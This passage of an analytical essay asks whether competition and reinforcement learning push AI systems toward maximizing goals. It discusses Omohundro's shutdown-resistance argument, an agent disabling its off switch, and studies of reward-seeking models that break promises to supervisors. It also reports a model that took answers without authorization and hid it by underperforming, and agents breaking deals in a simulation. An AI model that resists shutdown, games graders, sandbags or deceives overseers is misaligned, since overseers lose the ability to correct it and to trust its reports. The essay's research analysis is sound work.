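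Omohundro allows for something similar in a point he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might benefit from changing its goals so that it values retaliation even when retaliating harms the agent, and then showing its rivals the change. They would be less likely to attack an agent they knew would strike back. So the commitments that competition rewards can include threats as well as promises.

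Software could make some commitments easy to check. A supplier could test a copy of the agent on thousands of invented deals, or ask a bank to hold the payment until the goods arrive. But tests miss rare behavior, and a capable model may notice that it is being tested. Where nobody can check, cheating can still be profitable. Claude Opus 5 set a record in the vending simulation despite breaking agreements. So competition is likely to weaken the constraints that partners can't observe and preserve some of those they can.

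Dropping constraints also doesn't turn a satisficer into a maximizer. If the office removed its travel system's rule against using other companies' discount codes, the system could use those codes, but it would still buy the first flight that met its requirements instead of searching for a better one.

### Jobs that last for weeks

Longer jobs seem to require something closer to a lasting goal. Suppose a job takes 15 working days, and each day the agent has a 5% chance of meeting an obstacle and giving up. It will finish 46% of such jobs. A more persistent agent, with a 1% chance of giving up each day, will finish 86%, and buyers will pay more for it.

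Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives a capable system further aims. Even a chess robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire more computing power and energy to help it win. A designer could give the system goals that conflict with these aims, but Omohundro thinks this has an economic cost. If he is right, a buyer who wants a persistent system may also get one that tries to preserve itself.

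However, the persistence that buyers need can come from outside the model. A coding agent on a three-week job can restart many times, and each time read a file that lists the goal, the finished steps and the next step. If someone deletes the file, the agent loses the goal. In Vaid's experiments, the habit of cheating also mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

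A goal can also have an end. An agent told to move a company's records to a new system by 31 March and then stop has no reason to keep working in April. It does have a reason to avoid being switched off before the job is done, and how far it would go to avoid this depends on whether it is a maximizer.

Suppose the move has an 8% chance of failing, failure would cost the company €10,000, and each extra safeguard costs €100 and halves the remaining risk. The first safeguard saves an average of €400, the second saves €200, and the third saves €100, which only covers its cost, so the company wants two safeguards, or at most three. An agent that maximized the chance of finishing would keep adding safeguards forever, because the chance never reaches 100%, and disabling its off switch could be one of them. The company therefore has good reason to replace that agent with one that stops at two.

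So an AI can work for weeks toward an objective, as the goal claim predicts, without having any goal beyond the job. But training could still produce one. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that training might favor a single goal that applies in all contexts, because widely useful patterns of thinking get reinforced in more situations. A model trained on thousands of different long jobs may have learned something more general than how to finish each one.

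### Training for the grader

Developers compete partly on measured performance, which they improve with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a grader, usually automatic, scores what the model does. Instead of learning to do what its developers want, a model could learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. This habit, called reward-seeking, earns high scores on many different tasks, so training could reinforce it even if nobody asked for it.

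*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the mechanism in a toy model. The reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, but some actions also had a trait that didn't affect it. During training, the trait became more common if good actions had it more often than bad ones, and less common if the reverse was true. The Price equation tracked these changes closely. They are the same kind of side effect as the loss of accuracy in the simulated market that charged agents for length. The trait couldn't spread if no action had it, which is a small-scale example of the variety condition.

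Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Both copies then got coding tasks they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

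The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of one training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two rates, which measures the grader's influence, grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their response to other authorities changed comparatively little.

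This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a trait that nobody intended, but it doesn't show that the trait always appears. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

The variety of the training tasks may explain some of the difference between models. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one task, a trick that works only on that task has up to 10,000 chances to improve. If the developer spreads them over 1,000 tasks, each such trick has about ten chances, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can improve on every task.

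The prediction depends on assumptions that *Physics of RL* calls "possibly unrealistic", including that reward-seeking gives the model an advantage on average. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking, so varied training should strengthen ordinary skills too.

Researchers are starting to measure these pressures in real training. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a formal framework for breaking down a change in a trait into the training pressures behind it. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the framework is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

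This argument has the best experimental support of the arguments for maximizers, and reward-seeking could give a model something close to a single objective across many tasks. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property a model has only in particular kinds of situations. A model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and rely on other habits in ordinary conversation. A model can also care about the grader without always choosing the option that scores highest, just as a student can want to pass an exam without trying for full marks.

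It is hard to predict how a model that seeks a grader's approval will behave when no grader is present. It might do what an imagined grader would like, which could be harmless. A model that seeks approval only to protect some other goal would be more worrying, because it would have no reason to behave well once approval stopped mattering. One model described in Anthropic's documents on Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without authorization, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

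A monopolist that trained its models the same way could get the same result, so competition isn't necessary. But competition matters if it makes developers train harder for scores or check less carefully for side effects. Customers could counter that pressure by dropping a model that breaks its promises. However, Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker can pass alignment tests by giving the graders what they want, so customers and developers may not discover the problem in time.

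### Harm without a maximizer

Even if none of these arguments works, competition could still harm people. Suppose ten news apps each try new features until one feature lengthens reading time by 1%, then stop until the next quarter. Each app is a satisficer, and none searches for the most addictive design. Yet after five years, people spend 22% longer reading. If the apps that hold readers longest also attract the most advertising, the market will move even faster toward longer reading times.

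In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) argues that this happens in many fields, from popular culture to academia. Competing systems pursue measures that are easier to track than their real goals, and those that pursue the measures most efficiently survive. Tan thinks this brings short-term success but removes the variety people need to adapt and flourish. The article is a perspective piece that doesn't test this mechanism, so it is more useful for describing the mechanism than for judging its strength. The same could happen with AI products. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that people will become attached to AI systems that are charming, plead not to be turned off, or imitate dead relatives. Such systems could become hard to remove even if they don't maximize anything.

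The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more extreme outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In one of his stories, companies hand their management to AI because it is faster, and then trade more and more with other automated companies. People can no longer follow what the companies are doing or tell whether it benefits anyone. Production keeps growing until it uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The companies push production hard, but the outcome doesn't depend on any one of them, because if one slowed down, others would take over its business. Replacing a single bad system therefore wouldn't help.

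One objection is that the companies' owners also need to breathe. If each company's AI served its owners well, it would warn them early and help them agree on limits. The story therefore seems to work only if the AI systems serve their owners badly, which brings back the problem of individual systems' goals. But a warning may not be enough. In the example of automated military command, both sides knew the risks and each still gained by automating. A company's owners could be in the same position, unless a government imposed limits on all the companies, as California did with Waymo.

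In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, a government can fund itself by taxing automated companies and has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies and governments would each make sensible-looking decisions to use AI, and people would slowly lose influence even if every system did what its operator asked.

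But institutions also look after people they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote and other people care about them. Norway stayed a democracy after oil made its government rich, but it is weak evidence about a country that has automated its hospitals, ministries and army. As Kulveit and colleagues could point out, Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run all three.
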